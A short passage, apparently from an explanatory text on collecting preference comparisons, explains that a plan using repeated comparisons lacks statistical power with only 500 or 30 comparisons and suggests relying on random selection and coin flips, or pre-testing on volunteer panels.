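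The plan does not work well with few comparisons. With 500 comparisons and the same proportions, there would be 50 repeats of each kind, too few to detect the difference in the example above. A developer with so few comparisons should drop the repeats, keep the random share and rely on the coin flips. The manufacturer of a home robot that asks its owner 30 questions would have to run the tests beforehand on a panel of volunteers, using the same selection rule.
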